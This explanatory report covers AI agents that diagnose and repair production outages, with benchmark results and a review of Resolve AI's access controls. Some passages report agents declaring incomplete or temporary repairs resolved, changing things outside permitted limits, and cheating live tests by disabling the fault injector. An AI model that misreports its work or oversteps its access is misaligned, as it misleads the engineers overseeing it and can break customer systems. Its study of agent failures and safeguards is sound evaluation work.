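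At 14:00 an engineer mistakenly lowers the limit from 20 connections per pod to 2. The three pods now have six connections in total, which can handle only 60 of the 100 checkouts that arrive each second. The rest wait in a queue until they time out, so about 40% of checkouts fail.

### From alerts to an incident

Five alerts go off in the next few minutes. Checkout is slow, checkout is returning errors, the website is returning errors, completed orders have fallen, and a disk on the server behind the company's careers page is nearly full.

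The first step is to group the alerts. Grafana Labs' *Configure alert grouping* says this lets engineers see one problem instead of a flood of messages. Grouping by time alone would put the careers server's full-disk alert with the rest, and grouping by service name alone would separate the website's errors from checkout's. A better rule is to use the dependencies in the knowledge graph. The website depends on checkout, so their alerts probably belong together, and nothing connects the careers server to either.

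Grouping alerts is much harder when several things break at once. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) ran three test applications with about six faults active at a time, more than most companies would ever face. Depending on the application, between 39% and 76% of the alerts could have come from more than one of those faults.

The agent also has to judge whether anything is wrong, because a gap in the telemetry can set off an alert while customers notice nothing. Here, the payment company's records show the same drop in orders as the shop's metrics, so the incident is real. Resolve AI promises in *Investigates like your best engineer on every on-call* that its agents will tell noise from real incidents. Causely's experiment on a healthy shop showed that agents find false alarms difficult.

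### Testing several explanations at once

Next, Resolve AI's agent lists possible causes based on the customer's architecture, recent deployments and the current state of the systems. The software then starts specialised agents that search logs, metrics, traces, infrastructure and code for evidence on each cause at the same time. Microsoft's *Deep Investigation* describes a similar product that tests two to four theories in parallel and shows the engineer which ones it rejected.

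A good test looks for something that one cause would produce and the others would not.

| Possible cause | What it would produce | What the agents find |
|---|---|---|
| A surge in traffic | More requests before the first errors | 100 requests a second until the errors start, then 130 |
| A bad release of the checkout code at 13:40 | Errors only in pods that run the new code | Equal error rates in two pods with the new code and one with the old |
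| A slow database | Longer queries | Queries as fast as before, and a database with less work to do |
| Too few connections | All connections in use and a queue for them | 2 of 2 connections in use in every pod, and a limit that fell from 20 to 2 at 14:00 |

The rise in traffic is a result of the failure, though a careless agent could mistake it for the cause. Requests rise because customers whose checkouts fail try again. The rise comes after the first errors, and the service could have handled 600 requests a second before the settings changed.

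The new code cannot explain the errors, although the release looks more suspicious because it began 20 minutes before the trouble. The team was rolling the code out gradually, and the one pod still running the old version fails as often as the other two.

The small pool also predicts that the shop will complete 60 checkouts a second, and that is how many it completes.

If each of these checks takes two minutes, agents working in parallel finish in two minutes, while a single agent working down the list needs up to eight. The parallel search usually costs more, because a single agent can stop when it finds the answer. Grafana Labs' *A tale of two incident responses* describes a real investigation that divided the work similarly. Some agents checked the metrics of a database's connection pool, others checked the timing of deployments in the logs, and others followed traces. Together they identified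 one type of request as the likely cause.

### Naming the cause and proving it

An agent could have reached the right answer in the checkout example with much less work by guessing from the logs. They are full of messages about requests that timed out while waiting for a database connection, and a pool that is too small is an obvious explanation. But slow queries that held connections for too long would produce the same messages, as would a bug in the new release that failed to return connections to the pool. The distinction matters because engineers would have to restore the setting if the pool is too small, speed up the queries if they are slow, and undo the release if it contains the bug.

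To prove its diagnosis, the agent needs evidence that someone lowered the connection limit at 14:00, that all the connections were then in use, that checkouts waited and timed out, and that the website showed the errors to customers. Restoring the limit would also test the diagnosis, but it would already be a repair.

The final report should contain this chain, a timeline and the reasons for rejecting the other explanations. Without those reasons, an engineer who sees the 13:40 release on the timeline would probably waste time investigating it. Resolve AI's *Agent Teams investigate incidents in parallel. Engineers steer and remediate through Workbench* shows a sample report on a database whose transactions kept failing. Code deployed 8 to 13 days earlier used a column and a table that did not exist, because nobody had run the scripts to create them. The report separates this fault from what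 set off the alert, a rise in errors involving the missing table.

Resolve AI also attaches a confidence score to each root cause. A score of 90% is useful only if about nine in ten diagnoses with that score are right, which customers could check against their own incidents.

### Tests on recorded failures

Researchers usually test diagnosis by fault injection. They break a test system on purpose, so they know the true cause and can compare an agent's answer with it. Some record the broken system and give every agent the same recording.

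*Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 754 recorded failures of 57 types in two demonstration applications, a shop with 11 services and a train-ticket system with 41. The researchers ran 12 diagnostic tools after each fault took effect and stored the results, about 600 per case for the shop and 1,700 for the ticket system. An agent chooses which tool to use on which component and receives the stored result. It then picks the faulty component and the type of fault from lists. Of 11 models, GLM-5.1 did best on the shop, getting both right in 78% of cases, and GPT-5 did best on the ticket system, with 68%. The 11 models averaged 59% on the shop and 49% on the ticket system.

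For each case, Wang and colleagues also listed the facts an investigator would need to establish, three on average. GPT-5 named the right cause in 68% of the shop's failures, but in almost half of those cases it had not collected all the facts. In one investigation, an agent correctly blamed an artificial delay in the product catalogue's code, which contained a three-second pause, but it had never opened the code. An agent choosing from a list could easily have guessed that answer. *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* (2026) calls this problem "keyword luck".

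Wang and colleagues read 100 of the investigations that had reached the right answer with incomplete evidence, to check whether the agents had proved their answers in a way the researchers had not thought of. Only 5% contained valid evidence of another kind. In 73%, the agent had stopped at a revealing log message without tracing it to its source, and in 22% the evidence still fitted more than one cause.

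Wang and colleagues classify exhausted database connections, the fault in the checkout example, as easy among the 57 fault types. On the ticket system, GPT-5 was right in 88% of the easy cases and 89% of the medium ones, but in none of the hard ones. The hard cases were performance faults, such as overloaded processors and slow networks, which can leave every service looking healthy. The best model solved 29% of them. A company whose outages are mostly slowdowns should therefore expect much lower accuracy than the overall scores.

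In *OpenRCA 2.0*, Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026) scored agents on the path they gave from cause to symptom as well as on their answer. The researchers knew which fault they had injected, so they could trace its effects forward from one service to the next, which is more reliable than working backwards from the symptoms. Averaged over 11 models and 500 cases, agents named at least one service that was at fault in 76.0% of cases and linked it to the symptom by a verified path in 61.5%.

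Agents named exactly the right set of root causes in only 20.7% of cases. An agent that lists three possible causes, one of them correct, passes the looser test but fails this one. Engineers would still find such a list helpful, but software that makes repairs by itself could change two healthy services.

### Tests on live systems

Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) argue in *SREGym* that a test built on a recording can't measure the skill it should, which is forming an idea, trying something and watching how the system responds. Their 90 problems run on live Kubernetes systems, where agents can read metrics, logs and traces and run commands. The faults range from wrong settings and code bugs to failing disks, and some problems combine two faults. In half of the runs, the researchers added distractions by causing two small disturbances every five minutes, each lasting two minutes and unrelated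 to the real fault.

The agent submits a written diagnosis before it attempts a repair, and the two are scored separately. Many earlier tests measured how closely the wording of a diagnosis resembled a reference answer. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026) points out that this method can hide partial errors. In SREGym, a language model instead answers nine yes-or-no questions about whether the diagnosis names the right component, describes the fault correctly and gets its extent right. The diagnosis passes if at least seven answers are yes. A human expert who marked 100 of the diagnoses agreed with the model on 95.

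Clark and colleagues tested two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, and one agent built for operations work, Stratus. Each agent attempted every problem three times, with and without distractions.

| Agent and model | Correct diagnoses, no distractions | Correct diagnoses, with distractions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 62.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 59.3% |
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 51.5% |
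| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 38.1% |

The gap between Claude Code and Codex is too small to mean much with 90 problems. The effect of the distractions is more convincing because three of the four combinations lost about ten percentage points. Production systems always contain some unrelated trouble, so the right-hand column is probably the better guide to real use. The 13 problems involving kinds of failure missing from older tests were also much harder. Without distractions, Claude Code diagnosed 38.5% of them and Codex 25.6%.

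Wang and colleagues object that in live tests, the same injected fault can vary in severity between runs, so two agents may not face the same problem. SREGym's repeated runs reduce this difficulty but don't remove it. Live tests can also let agents cheat. In two older ones, an agent could find the program causing the fault and switch it off, so Clark and colleagues hid that program in their own test.

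Both groups used demonstration applications with a few dozen services at most. Resolve AI's largest customers have far more components and years of undocumented history. But a commercial agent would already have a map of the system and notes on past incidents, which most of the agents in these tests lacked. It isn't obvious which difference matters more.

### Common errors, and what parallel agents can prevent

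Agents sometimes invent a cause. ORCA-bench, a test on recorded telemetry, has 884 tasks with an incident, plus 195 in which nothing is wrong to test whether an agent can report finding no fault. The weakest model on ORCA-bench gave an implausible, invented cause in 40% of its reports (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026, *Incident-Arena*). Better models presumably do so less often.

Agents also mistake symptoms for causes. In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) collected 5,000 investigations of 500 recorded faults and closely studied one agent's wrong answers, 104 with the model Qwen3.5-Plus and 50 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In about a third of the Qwen failures and 42% of the Sonnet failures, the agent focused on the most conspicuous problem and overlooked the less conspicuous service that had caused it. It misinterpreted the telemetry more often, in 62% of the Qwen failures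 and 86% of the Sonnet failures. For example, it might blame the service that recorded an error when the fault was in another service that the first one had called.

Another common error is to stop at the first plausible explanation. Clark and colleagues report that all their agents treated the first plausible anomaly they found as the failure they were looking for. In several runs, an agent found evidence of the real cause but ignored it because the evidence did not fit the anomaly the agent was already pursuing.

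Resolve AI argues, reasonably, that investigating several hypotheses in parallel prevents this, because the system gathers evidence on each instead of committing to one. For example, an agent that had settled on the 13:40 release as the cause might ignore the changed setting, but another agent assigned to the connection pool would still report it.

Parallel agents help less with the other errors. They cannot test a cause that is missing from the list. In one SREGym problem, a disk sometimes fails to return data. In three runs each, neither Stratus nor Claude Code proposed checking the disk, and both blamed the application's error handling. Agents that use the same model may also misread telemetry in the same way.

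Testing more hypotheses also increases the chance of confirming a wrong one. If four wrong explanations each have an independent 5% chance of passing their tests, at least one will pass in about 19% of investigations. The system then has to compare the explanations that passed, which an agent cannot do if it has access only to its own hypothesis.

Lu and colleagues compared different agent designs using the same model. Three agents that chose each query based on what they had just found were right in 78% to 80% of cases. An agent that fixed its hypotheses at the start and could search only three times was right in 48%. Another design, which assigned a separate agent to check each step of a trace in isolation, was right in 53%. The designs differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that dividing up an investigation is not enough if the agents don't use one another's findings. Resolve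 AI says its own software revises the plan as evidence comes in.

The evidence for checking an agent's work is better. Lu and colleagues gave agents an overview of the available data and instructions that warned them at the start about evidence agents often skip. The instructions also made them reconcile their answers with the evidence before finishing. Accuracy rose in all 14 combinations of agent, model and test they tried. On one set of 400 faults, accuracy rose from 43.5% to 52.5% and the cost per incident rose from 9 to 16 cents. On another set, the agents skipped less evidence but misread it about as often as before.

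The researchers investigated each of the 400 faults five times. Without the extra checks, a single attempt was right 43.5% of the time, but at least one of the five was right for 62.3% of the faults. So a system that runs several investigations will often have the correct answer among its results, but much of its success depends on picking it out.

Resolve AI redesigned its product along these lines in 2026. According to VentureBeat, the new version uses a team of agents that pursue several hypotheses, check each other's conclusions and build complete causal chains. SiliconANGLE had reported in February that the software assigned an agent to each possible cause, so the cross-checking and causal chains are probably the more important changes. Karis writes in *Failures That Led to 2x Agent Accuracy Improvement* that the architecture announced in May more than doubled the quality of root causes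 in internal evaluations. The improvement is consistent with the findings of Lu and colleagues, but its size is hard to interpret without the starting accuracy. An increase from 20% to 40% would leave most diagnoses wrong, while one from 45% to 90% would make the product dependable for many kinds of incident.

### Newer models

Most of the models in these tests are no longer the best available. Cloud-OpsBench covers GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, along with more recent open models such as GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The newest models in SREGym's published results are GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5.

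A better model can make an agent much more accurate. When Lu and colleagues replaced Qwen3.5-Plus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the same agent, accuracy rose from 79% to 90%. The gain was largest where the fault had spread through a long chain of services, with scores on the longest chains rising from 57% to 86%. In the cases the agents got right, however, their scores for reconstructing the links between services hardly changed, so the better model found more causes but didn't explain them more completely.

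The software around the model seems to matter more for the explanation than for the diagnosis. Wang and colleagues ran GLM-5.1 both in a simple loop and inside Codex, with the same tools and the same limit on tool use. On the ticket system, Codex raised the share of correct diagnoses from 55% to 67%, and the share of investigations with complete evidence from 38% to 81%. It used about 60% more tokens. Codex sometimes collected all the evidence it needed and still drew the wrong conclusion, since more investigations had complete evidence than a correct diagnosis.

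Today's best agents would probably score higher on diagnosis than the published results, but those results don't show how much of the gap on slowdowns and hardware faults has closed. Fu and colleagues tested some newer models, including GLM-5.3, but graded only whether the agents repaired the system, because their automatic checks of the stated cause had proved unreliable.

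## How agents repair failures, and how often the repairs hold

After a correct diagnosis, an engineer or a piece of software still has to change the running system to end the incident. In the checkout example, the agent has found that someone cut the connection limit from 20 to 2 at 14:00, but about 40% of orders still fail.

### Kinds of repair

Most repairs belong to one of five kinds, and only some of them would help the checkout service.

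| Repair | What it does | Effect on the checkout service |
|---|---|---|
| Roll back | Returns software or settings to an earlier version | Undoing the 14:00 change ends the failure; undoing the 13:40 release does nothing |
| Restart | Stops a program and starts a fresh copy | The pods come back with 2 connections each, and the errors return |
| Scale | Runs more copies, or gives them more memory or processing power | Seven pods would have 14 connections, enough for 140 checkouts a second |
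| Reconfigure | Gives a setting a new value | Raising the limit to 20 ends the failure |
| Correct code | Removes a bug and releases a new version | There is no bug, though programmers could make the service reject such a low limit |

Scaling would stop the errors, since about 130 requests arrive each second, but it would leave the bad setting in place. If the shop went back to three pods overnight, checkouts would fail again in the morning. Scaling is still a reasonable stopgap when nobody knows the cause.

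According to SiliconANGLE, Resolve AI's software suggests different repairs for different faults, and can write configuration scripts, changes to application code, and commands for kubectl, the standard tool for controlling Kubernetes. A single kubectl command can restart a service, change its number of pods or undo a release. Code changes take longer because someone has to review, build, test and release them, so engineers often undo the release first and fix the code afterwards. Neither SiliconANGLE's account nor the February post by Xanthos includes a figure for how often the suggested repairs succeed.

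### Repairing the checkout service

Suppose an engineer approves the agent's suggestion at 14:20, and the limit goes back to 20. The service can again handle 600 checkouts a second. If 130 new checkouts arrive each second and each times out after ten seconds, at most 1,300 are in the queue. The service can clear 470 of those a second while keeping up with new ones, so the queue is gone in about three seconds.

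Other damage can last much longer. Suppose the shop sets items aside when a customer starts to check out, and a clean-up program releases them if the checkout fails. About 70 checkout attempts a second, including retries, have been failing, but the program can release the items from only 20 a second. The backlog has grown by 50 a second for 20 minutes, to about 60,000 failed checkouts. Clearing it takes another 50 minutes, and meanwhile some products look sold out although nobody has bought them. The agent could shorten this by running more copies of the clean-up program.

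The agent also has to check that the service has recovered. One successful test order is not enough, because 60 of every 130 attempts succeeded during the outage, giving a test order a 46% chance of going through before any repair. A better check is to watch real traffic for several minutes. The shop should complete about 100 checkouts a second with no timeouts, and only about ten of the 60 connections should be in use at any moment. The number of items set aside should be falling.

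The repair should also survive a restart. Kubernetes starts each pod from a stored description, so if the agent raised the limit only in the running pods, the next pod to restart would come back with the old limit of two connections.

### Closed-loop operation

In closed-loop operation, the software chooses a repair, carries it out and measures the result without waiting for an engineer's approval. It then stops, tries something else or calls an engineer. The main advantage is speed. If an engineer needs ten minutes to wake up, read the report and approve the change, about 24,000 more of the shop's orders fail in that time.

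An always-on agent would go further by watching the systems continuously, keeping notes from one incident to the next and acting on early signs of trouble. Resolve AI is working towards this, and SiliconANGLE reported that the company plans to develop its own models to automate more tasks.

Google's *AI in SRE* argues that engineers should move from responding to incidents to setting limits on what agents may do. It calls attempts to preserve manual repair skills "counterproductive" where those skills cannot keep up with the scale of the systems. That advice looks premature because agents in published tests still need engineers to take over a large share of failures, though none of those tests included Resolve AI's product.

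### The right diagnosis and the wrong repair

An agent can identify the fault correctly and still choose a repair that does nothing. Qi, Luan and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* Their test, R2Act, contains 302 failures of eight types in a demonstration shop and lists the valid repairs for each failure. A model reads the logs, events and metrics, names the faulty service and fault type, and chooses a repair and what to apply it to.

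The best configuration, a version of GLM that could look up additional material, named the right service in 99.7% of cases but chose a valid repair in 60.3%. The five models that could look things up chose invalid repairs for between 39.5% and 62.0% of the failures they had diagnosed fully correctly.

Many of the errors involved DNS. If the cart service cannot find another service because DNS is broken, restarting the cart service does not help, since it still depends on the same broken DNS. Faults in web traffic and memory led to similar errors. For example, an agent might restart a service when it should have undone a traffic rule.

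Qi and colleagues also tested a fixed set of rules, which were given the correct service and fault type for each failure. For example, the rules restarted a service after a pod failure and raised the memory limit after a memory fault. They produced a valid repair 59.9% of the time, almost the same rate as the best model. So even a correct service and fault type leave out much of what a repair needs, such as which traffic rule to undo. In the earlier example, "Checkout has a configuration fault" would be correct, but an engineer would still have to find out which setting to change.

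The researchers carried out only Qwen's plans on the live shop. All 146 valid plans restored the service, so the list of valid repairs seems sound. But R2Act caused its failures with Chaos Mesh, a fault injection tool, and Clark and colleagues object that the symptoms such tools create end only when someone stops the tool. R2Act is therefore better evidence about how models choose repairs than about how they carry them out. It also gave the models no second try, whereas an agent working on a live system can see that a repair has failed and try another.

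### Undoing a repair and trying again

Agents did better in SREGym, the test by Clark and colleagues, where they could keep working on the system for up to half an hour. A repair counted if the fault was gone and the system was healthy.

| Agent and model | Repaired, no distractions | Repaired, with distractions | Diagnosis and repair both right, with distractions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 61.1% | 39.6% |
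| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.6% | 76.3% | 53.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 63.7% | 61.9% | 45.9% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 41.9% | 26.7% |

Clark and colleagues attribute the top score to a feature of Stratus that undoes a failed repair before trying another. Without it, each failed attempt could leave a new problem behind. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, Stratus averaged 1.9 attempts after a correct diagnosis and 3.8 after a wrong one.

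Agents repaired the system in 68% to 89% of runs after a correct diagnosis, and in 22% to 62% after a wrong one. When the diagnosis was wrong, sometimes a familiar fix happened to work, and sometimes the agent noticed that the failure was continuing and changed its approach. A lucky repair still ends the outage, but engineers who read the agent's report would learn the wrong cause and might do nothing to prevent the next failure.

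The distractions lowered Stratus's score with Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 17 percentage points but barely changed Claude Code's. On the 13 problems with new kinds of failure, Stratus's score fell from 59.0% to 30.8%. One possible reason is that an agent that learns by trial and error has to see whether each attempt helped, and unrelated trouble makes that harder.

Repair scores also depend on how strictly researchers check the result. Clark and colleagues point out that in ITBench, an older test, a script that just kept restarting pods could pass 8 of 18 repair problems, because the alert cleared even though the defect remained.

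### Repairs that have to last

Fu and colleagues applied a much stricter check in October 2026 with Incident-Arena, a test of 20 tasks on three applications. Thirteen tasks use a chat system modelled on Slack, six use the business software ERPNext, and one uses the online shop software Saleor. An agent has an hour, can read metrics and logs, and can change only certain parts of the system.

The agent must clear two gates to pass a task. The outcome gate measures errors, speed and completed work during three minutes of fresh traffic after the agent finishes. For the safety gate, the researchers restart the repaired service or trigger the fault again to see whether the repair holds. They also check that the agent made only permitted changes and left protected data intact. A scripted repair passes every task, while doing nothing always fails.

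The researchers ran ten models at every available effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it acts, in 3,000 trials total. The best configuration, GPT-6 Astra at its second-highest setting, passed about 64% of its trials. The table shows averages over all effort settings.

| Model | Trials passed | Chance of passing the same task three times in a row | Average cost per trial |
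|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59% | 41% | $3.28 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 35% | $2.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44% | 24% | $3.99 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 39% | 17% | $0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | 18% | $2.51 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 15% | $2.30 |

The other four models averaged 26% to 31%. The test had only 20 tasks, so the margins of error are wide. The 95% interval is 43% to 74% for GPT-6 Astra and 39% to 69% for Claude Opus 5.5, so either model could be better.

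Success depended heavily on the task. GPT-6 Astra passed all 15 of its trials on three tasks and none on four others. A company would first have to find out which kinds of failure an agent always handles well. It might then reasonably let the agent repair those and keep engineers in charge of the rest.

Newer models helped more than extra reasoning did. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54% of its trials and Claude Opus 5 passed 36%, although GPT-6 Sol barely improved on GPT-5.6 Sol. Among the eight models with five effort settings, the pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, while the average cost rose from $1.46 to $3.38. The increase in the pass rate is small enough that it could be due to chance. The rate rose by about ten percentage points on tasks with several faults and fell slightly on tasks with one.

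### What goes wrong after the right change

Agents in Incident-Arena took their first correct action after a median of 3.3 minutes. In 1,638 trials, they made every change in the researchers' own solution, but only 966 of those trials (59%) passed.

Of the 672 that failed, 340 failed only the outcome gate. In some, the agent declared success while a service was still restarting or a queue was still draining. More often, the fault had left damage, such as a backlog or duplicate records, and the system did not recover until someone dealt with it, so waiting longer would not have helped. An agent would make the same mistake in the checkout example if it restored the limit and closed the incident without checking the clean-up program.

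Another 329 failed a safety check. In 145 of them, the agent moved a maintenance job to a time that was still unsafe. In 38, it repaired a connection pool but then raised the limit above the permitted maximum. On the checkout service, the equivalent would be restoring the limit to 20 and then raising it to 200 as a precaution, which could overload the database.

Agents that stopped making changes after completing the full repair passed 70% of the time, compared with 53% for those that made further changes. Fu and colleagues conclude that an agent should test the repair under real traffic and then change nothing else. The advice is sensible, but these figures don't prove it. An agent that sees the system recover has no reason to make more changes, so the agents that stopped may have had easier cases.

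Many other trials failed because the agent repaired only part of the problem. On the 12 tasks with more than one fault, the agent made some but not all of the necessary changes in 595 trials. It passed 15 of those trials and reported that the work was complete in 549 of them.

Repairs that did not last contributed to 782 failures. In these cases, the change was in place when the agent finished but disappeared after a restart or failed when the fault's trigger recurred. In 448 failures, some of which also had other problems, the agent changed something outside the permitted list, usually in a different part of the system from the fault. The checks were hidden and the instructions were deliberately brief, so agents might break fewer limits if a company spelled out those limits.

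In a separate experiment, an agent often mistook a brief recovery for a lasting one. The researchers had a program break a database again about once a second, so that no repair could hold. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that it had resolved the fault. Each time, it had tried one write just before the fault returned, and the write had succeeded. In 17 runs of the normal task, where repairs could hold, the same agent repaired the fault and reported it correctly every time.

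### Several failures at once

Single faults are easier to repair because most of the symptoms have one source, so the agent has less to sort out. It is also easier to tell whether a repair worked, because if the errors continue, the repair was probably wrong or incomplete. When several faults are active, a correct repair may leave most of the alerts on, and an agent that undoes repairs that seem to have failed might undo a good one.

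In September 2026, Tian and colleagues tested agents under an extreme version of these conditions in *SRE-Marathon*. Each run introduced about 60 faults at an increasing rate over an hour, then none for half an hour. Up to 11 faults were active at once, nearly twice the average. Some faults came from code changes that had passed their tests, so agents could roll back a release or correct the code, as well as restart, scale or reconfigure services.

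The agents worked in turns, as an always-on agent might. Every two minutes, an agent received all the alerts so far and its own notes, and had up to 110 seconds to investigate and act. The test system removed each fault after 4 to 12 minutes, and a repair counted only if it worked before then.

For each fault, *a* is 1 if the agent correctly linked the fault's alerts to an incident, *b* is 1 if it found the exact service and the faulty code or setting, and *c* is 1 if it repaired the fault in time. Each is otherwise 0. The score is

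100 × (1 − *d*/2) × the average of (*a* + *ab* + *abc*)/3 over all faults,

where *d* is 1 if the agent attempted a forbidden action, such as deleting the whole test system, and 0 if it did not. Finding a fault therefore earns credit only after correct grouping, and a repair earns credit only after both.

Suppose an agent faces ten faults. It correlates seven with the right incidents, locates four of those and repairs one of the four. It earns 7 + 4 + 1 = 12 points out of a possible 30, which gives a score of 40. A single attempt at a forbidden action would cut the score to 20.

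Keep-agent scored highest of the ten methods, at 41.3, almost entirely for grouping alerts and finding causes. It groups alerts by fixed rules and calls a language model once per turn for causes and repairs. With the model Kimi K2.5, it grouped the alerts for 77.5% of the faults, found the causes of 49.1% and repaired 1.7%. A script with no language model repaired the most faults in time, 2.4%, by looking up each alert in a table and performing the listed action.

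The agents often acted on the right service but chose the wrong remedy, as in R2Act. One simple agent with Kimi K2.5 took 44 of its 46 actions on services whose faults it never repaired. In another run, Claude Code identified a service with a bad release, but tried two configuration changes and a patch that the test system rejected before rolling the release back. By then the fault was due to disappear in two minutes, and the service did not recover in time for the repair to count.

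Some agents seemed to make matters worse. With one agent running on Kimi K2.5, users had about 50% more failed or slow requests than with no agent. But this measure is unreliable. Another agent, OpsMem, took only five actions in three runs with the same model and still came out 24% worse than no agent, so much of the variation must have causes other than the agents' actions.

The 2.4% figure far understates how often agents could repair ordinary failures. The researchers chose inexpensive models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and spent less than $8 on each run. The time limits were also very short. In SREGym, agents took between 6 and 22 minutes on average to repair a single problem, counting timed-out runs as 30 minutes. Most engineers would probably fail too, since AWS and Cloudflare both took far longer than 12 minutes to diagnose their outages in late 2025.

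Differences between the models explain only part of the gap between the two tests. Kimi K2.5 repaired about 40% of the problems in SREGym but no more than 2.3% of the faults in Tian and colleagues' test. They also ran shorter tests with one of their agents, in which each fault stayed active until the end. That agent repaired 50% of the faults in runs with five faults, 18% in runs with ten, and 0.6% in the full runs. The shorter tests differed in other ways, including how often the agent could act, so it is unclear how much of the decline came from the number of faults. But most companies' incidents resemble the five-fault runs more than the full ones.

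### Comparison with human administrators

Unlike the tests above, *DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) had people attempt the same repairs as the automated systems. It used 106 failures prepared in live databases running PostgreSQL, a widely used database program, to compare database administrators with six general language models and two specialised database agents using GPT-5.5.

The human administrators repaired 93.4% of the failures safely, and the best automated system repaired 17.9%. Across all 848 automated runs, the systems diagnosed the fault correctly in 32.7%, achieved the required result in 19.6%, and did so safely in 12.4%. More than a third of the successful repairs broke a safety rule. The rate of safe repairs fell from 19.6% on the easy failures to 7.6% on the hard ones.

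The low rate of correct diagnoses suggests that these models had trouble understanding database faults as well as repairing them. A single database has thousands of measurements, and several remedies may work, each with different side effects. *DBA-Bench* predates the results for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest models in Incident-Arena, and these two would probably do better. But *DiagDBench* (2026), a larger test with 454 cases published in November, found persistent weaknesses in several database agents. Even if the newest models tripled the best score in *DBA-Bench*, they would safely repair about 54% of the failures, still well below the administrators' rate.

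## Access to live systems, and the damage it can do

The damage an operations agent can do depends on its access as well as on how often it is wrong, because a wrong repair does no harm if the agent cannot carry it out.

### Five levels of access

| Level | What the agent could do about the failing checkout service | What a mistake could cost |
|---|---|---|
| Read telemetry | See the full connection pools and the failed orders | Time spent on a false lead, or a leak of customer data from the logs |
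| Read code | Find the edit that lowered the limit, if the setting is stored with the code | The same, plus a leak of source code and any passwords left in it |
| Propose an action | Suggest raising the limit to 20 | A bad suggestion that a tired engineer follows |
| Act after approval | Raise the limit when an engineer clicks a button | An outage, if the agent and the engineer are both wrong |
| Act alone | Raise the limit at once | An outage or lost data before anyone has looked |

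The first two levels change nothing in production, but they can still expose a lot of information. To connect an account on Amazon's cloud, Resolve AI asks the customer for a role with two of Amazon's standard read-only policies, one for monitoring data and another, SecurityAudit, for security settings across the account. A thief who obtained that role would learn how the customer defends its systems. In *Resolve AI Agent Security Risks*, the security company Adversa AI says the product's main risk is the range of telemetry and credentials its agents can access.

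Google uses a similar scale, from L0 (people do everything) to L4 (the agent tries one repair after another until the system recovers). Its agent, AI Operator, needs an engineer's approval for critical operations but repairs minor incidents alone. Google lets an agent act alone on a kind of incident only after sustained success on past cases for which human experts have verified the correct repair. Judging each kind of incident separately makes sense, since even the best model in Incident-Arena always repaired some failures and never repaired others.

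### What Resolve AI's agents may do

By default, the agents have read-only access. According to Resolve AI's *Security*, as it stood in July 2026, two optional features can make changes. One silences alerts, and the other opens pull requests (proposed code changes). An engineer must approve each action, and someone must still review and merge each pull request. The model that proposes an action cannot carry it out; a separate program does so after approval.

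Resolve AI's *Mitigation Actions* describes how the agent proposes an action, such as silencing an alert for 60 minutes, with its reasons and a risk level. An engineer then approves or rejects the proposal in Resolve AI's interface or in Slack. Unanswered proposals expire, and engineers can cancel a silence early. Silencing alerts is the only action listed as supported, although the introduction also mentions undoing a suspect code change.

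The defaults are less clear than the procedure. Resolve AI describes silencing as on by default for every customer in one place, but in another it describes every type of action as off until the customer enables it. Either way, the software can't silence anything until the customer replaces its read-only credentials. For code, according to Resolve AI's *Git*, the tools for proposing changes are on by default if the customer connects through a GitHub app and off if it uses only an access token. That is hard to reconcile with the security page, according to which the customer must explicitly enable both features.

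Resolve AI rates silencing alerts as low-risk because an engineer can cancel the silence, but canceling it doesn't recover the time already lost. If an agent mistook the checkout outage for noise and an engineer approved a 60-minute silence, as many as 144,000 orders could fail before the alerts came back.

Resolve AI's product pages describe agents with more freedom. *Agents run your software. Engineers run the agents* lists actions such as reverting code changes and running GitHub workflows, scripts that can release software. Customers decide what runs without approval, and *Your on-call engineers start every shift with answers, not alerts* describes an option to "let agents handle known patterns autonomously". By December 2026 the home page, *AI Lab building models and SRE agents*, advertised software that closes 80% of on-call pages on its own. Many of those need no repair, because the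 company's figure includes noise and harmless patterns.

These pages contradict the documentation, which requires a human for every change. The documentation may be out of date or cover only part of the product. Claire Yin, an engineer at the company, writes in *What it takes to let an agent take action in production* that a team can turn off automatic execution, so at least some customers presumably have it. In May, Xanthos described a set of "relatively risk-free" actions that most technology companies would probably leave to an agent, according to VentureBeat's *Resolve AI says the AI coding boom is breaking production systems*.

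Coinbase is more cautious. According to a customer profile by Resolve AI (2026), the agents at Coinbase have no access to its source code or its own runbooks. They rely on telemetry and on records of deployments and infrastructure changes, so the time savings that Coinbase reports did not require access to code. In the checkout example, however, such agents might see that connections ran out just after a deployment, but they could not read the code change that caused the problem. Coinbase expects to automate more as it gives the agents access to its code.

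### Safeguards

The simplest safeguard is to give an agent few permissions. Yin writes that Resolve AI's agents can do no more than the user they act for, and that users cannot approve actions they aren't allowed to take themselves. It is less clear whose permissions should apply when an alert starts the agent at night. Google gives each agent its own identity and grants permissions only when a task needs them, because an agent with a developer's permanent access could bring down services worldwide after a single bad prompt. Microsoft's *Run modes* treats permission and approval as separate conditions, so even an agent that needs no approval cannot touch a resource outside its role.

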